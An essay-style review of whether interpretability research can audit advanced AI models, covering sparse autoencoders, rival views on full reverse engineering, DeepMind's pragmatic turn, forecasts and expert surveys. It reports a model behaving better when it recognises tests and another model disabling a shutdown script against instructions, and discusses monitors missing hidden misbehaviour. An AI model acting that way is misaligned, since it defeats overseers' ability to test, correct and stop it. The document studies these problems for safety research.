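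Hubinger's post doesn't specify tests, but each step makes a prediction that researchers could check:

| Step | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small models become confusing as they grow | Their concepts remain muddled whatever tool researchers use | Better tools recover clean concepts from the same models |
| Stronger models become clearer | With equal effort, more feature labels pass blind tests, by a wider margin over random baselines | The share that passes stays flat or falls |
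| Beyond human level, concepts become alien | More features affect behaviour but have no description that passes a test | Descriptions pass just as often where models outperform people |

Superposition is a rival explanation for the first step. A small network's concepts may be correct but overlap, in which case they only seem confused because researchers misread them.

The evidence on the second step is mixed. Gao and colleagues found many features hard to interpret, especially in GPT-4, and larger models needed larger dictionaries. That counts against steady improvement, unless the problem is the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than GPT-4's concepts. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed Hubinger's post, pointed out that people find their own concepts clear, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from neurons. A network's concepts could likewise become crisper but harder to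 audit.

On the third step, Filan noted that Go players had learned from the moves of strong programs but not, as far as he knew, from studying their internals. The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero are a partial counterexample, since four grandmasters could learn them even though they went beyond human play. This fits Olah's earlier reply to a commenter about the Go program AlphaGo Zero. He hoped people could understand its abstractions with effort, and expected more capable models to take more effort. But results from one board game and four exceptional players are weak evidence about how well an auditor could understand a general-purpose model.

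### Whether a complete description is possible

A bolder claim behind the conjecture is that, with enough work, researchers could translate a network into code that people understand. Olah thought this code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but would be faithful to the network. Under his colleague Gabriel Goh's working definition, the readable version is faithful if it can replace the original without affecting its final accuracy. By that standard, the GPT-4 dictionary was far from a full description, because GPT-4 predicted text much worse when it used the dictionary's reconstructions.

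Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that a network's workings probably can't be translated into an explanation people can understand. They compare networks to brains and weather systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, and meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracing every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can work with is perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, so it would have to leave out all but a billionth of the data. They reason that if so short an explanation were possible, the model itself could have been far smaller.

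Their *AI Frontiers* article also points to the field's record. In 2021 researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, a language model, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing one behaviour in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The parts they identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

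The comparison of sizes assumes that one person must hold the whole explanation in mind. Nobody can hold the whole Linux kernel in mind either, but programmers can look up and check the part they need. The comparison with brains is also weaker than it looks. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that researchers can read every activation in a network and rerun it with a single change. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain.

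*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, lists interpretability findings that led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns, inspired improvements to a competing type of language model. These findings counter the claim that the field has produced nothing useful, but they don't show that researchers can audit a model.

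Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more convincingly that any explanation that keeps only the main patterns loses the exceptions, which are often where the risks are. But representation engineering, the alternative they prefer, has the same problem. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or adjust traits such as honesty, and a single pattern for honesty will have exceptions too.

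Leo Gao, who worked on both the GPT-4 dictionary and OpenAI's weight-sparse models, argues for continuing the work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks progress towards it is measurable. The name-picking circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 had 26 heads with 64 channels each, 1,664 in total, and left out the multi-layer perceptrons. Weight-sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models instead of explaining an existing one.

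Gao prefers to test a feature label by replacing the feature's real activations with those the label predicts, then checking whether the model still performs as well. He says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. He takes this as evidence that the field has a demanding target, but a sceptic could see it as failure. The trend over the next few years should help to decide between these views. Gao's next goal is a readable version of GPT-1, the first and smallest of OpenAI's GPT models. If that version could replace GPT-1 without loss, the claim that such systems resist description would need revising, though larger models might not have the same kind of structure. Gao hopes they share patterns that would make each one easier to understand than the last.

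### How much understanding is enough

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up its goal of complete reverse engineering. The team now picks a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It gives several reasons for the change besides its disappointing results with SAEs. When researchers remove one component, others often compensate, which makes causal experiments harder to interpret. Transparent designs show no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most capable models. Those models also now do things worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested.

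One of the DeepMind team's examples comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this simple method, which didn't require understanding the rest of the model. The team notes that the direction might itself have contained something related to misalignment, but doubts that it did.

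Researchers investigated another example without white-box tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. When they stated that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied.

Nanda has also become wary of explanations that look complete. He described to Wiblin a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the stored fact. According to Nanda, it had only added a stronger signal that overrode the old fact. Later work found that mentioning the tower before asking where Barack Obama was born could make the model answer "Rome".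 An auditor who accepted the first explanation might believe that a model had lost dangerous knowledge when the knowledge was only suppressed. Nanda also co-wrote the first account of group multiplication, which two later papers corrected. He says he thinks he believes the third paper but isn't entirely sure.

Nanda therefore expects a high chance of moderate benefits from interpretability, where he once saw a small chance of enormous ones. Wiblin's summary gives a rough target of detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, which would give an 81 per cent chance of catching a randomly chosen concept on one occasion. If misses were independent, checking on ten occasions would raise the chance to almost 90 per cent. More checks could not raise it above 90 per cent, because a tenth of the concepts would never be detected. That may be enough for a monitor that works alongside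 other safeguards, but it isn't enough to show that a model has no hidden aims. Nanda thinks no other method could show that either.

The main worry about partial tools is that the tenth they miss may not stay random. If developers use a tool's warnings to decide which models to keep, or train a model to avoid them, they favour misbehaviour that the tool can't detect. A commenter on Gao's post argues that this limits how useful any partial method can become, and that deeper understanding might hold up better because it lets developers correct a problem at its source. Gao compares partial methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. Such a fix may fail without warning because nobody knows why it worked.

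Others object to the emphasis on measurable tasks. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and thinks that demanding results within ten years discourages such work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and a score end up putting the score first. The DeepMind team partly agrees. It warns that a lie detector could pass a test by catching only explicit admissions, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. Its main answer is that researchers can also measure understanding, by using an explanation to predict what an intervention will do and checking the result.

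The two camps are closer than their goals suggest. Another commenter on Gao's post asked what full understanding would mean in practice. The commenter argued that no person could hold every detail of a large model in mind, and that someone answering one question at a time would still need to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidated the answer. If the answer only had to be more reliable than today's, the commenter saw little difference from DeepMind's approach. The commenter still wants ambitious projects to continue, and the DeepMind team says it isn't asking for them to stop. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much assurance a developer should need before releasing a model, which experiments on networks can't settle.

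### How much time there is

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the most specific forecast. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he said he would bet strongly on achieving, within five to ten years, a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that users could exploit. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI before and after treatment. He based this forecast on recent progress with features and circuits, and on the results of Anthropic's hidden-objective game.

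The same essay warned that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would be three to nine years before the scan. Amodei proposed using export controls on chips to gain a year or two. That is less than even the shortest gap, though he stressed that partial progress also helps. Anthropic separately set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

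That goal is hard to assess, because nobody can count the problems that audits of released models miss. Since the essay, tests with known answers, such as AuditBench and those by Karvonen and colleagues on natural behaviour, have not favoured white-box tools overall. Better tools may change this by 2030, so the longer forecast could still prove correct. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that MRI itself shows blood flow in regions of the brain and can't trace thoughts neuron by neuron. On their view, a useful scan of a model may be possible, but it would support their approach more than detailed circuit tracing.

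Beliefs about timing also affect which research seems worthwhile. The DeepMind team wants results within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that human-level AI is two to five years away. The commenter who defended Gao's approach allows ten years for the work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Automated research could narrow the gap between the two positions, but only if people can check the explanations it produces.

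Forecasters also disagree about the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, and 2037 for the public. These forecasts indicate how fast models may improve at software, but not when anyone will be able to audit them.

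### What expert opinion can add

Researchers know things that don't appear in papers, such as which attempts failed and whether an obstacle is becoming easier to overcome. Nanda's change of mind is informative for this reason, and because people usually find it easier to defend work they have invested in than to give it up. His team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a profile from a research training programme, dates his growing pessimism about ambitious work to the middle of that year.

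Most of the others argue for approaches they have a stake in. Amodei's company plans to use interpretability as a commercial advantage, Gao helped develop weight-sparse models, and Hendrycks works on representation engineering. Having a stake doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to give their arguments more weight than their confidence. Their opinions also aren't independent, because they all draw on many of the same experiments. They broadly agree about how little is understood today. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes Gao in 2024 saying it is "quite accurate" that people don't understand how neural networks work, and reports that the heads of three leading AI companies have acknowledged this too.

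Large surveys reduce the influence of any one person's stake, but their results are sensitive to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey by AI Impacts, a research project, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. It gave the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

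The survey, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023, also asked whether users would be able to know the true reasons for AI systems' choices by 2028. Respondents might answer no because they expect that nobody will be able to find the reasons, or that companies will find them and keep them private. Others might answer yes because they trust a model's written reasoning, which can be wrong about how the model reached its answer. AI Impacts chose respondents for their publications in AI generally, not for experience with interpretability. Its announcement of a 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, doesn't mention the question.
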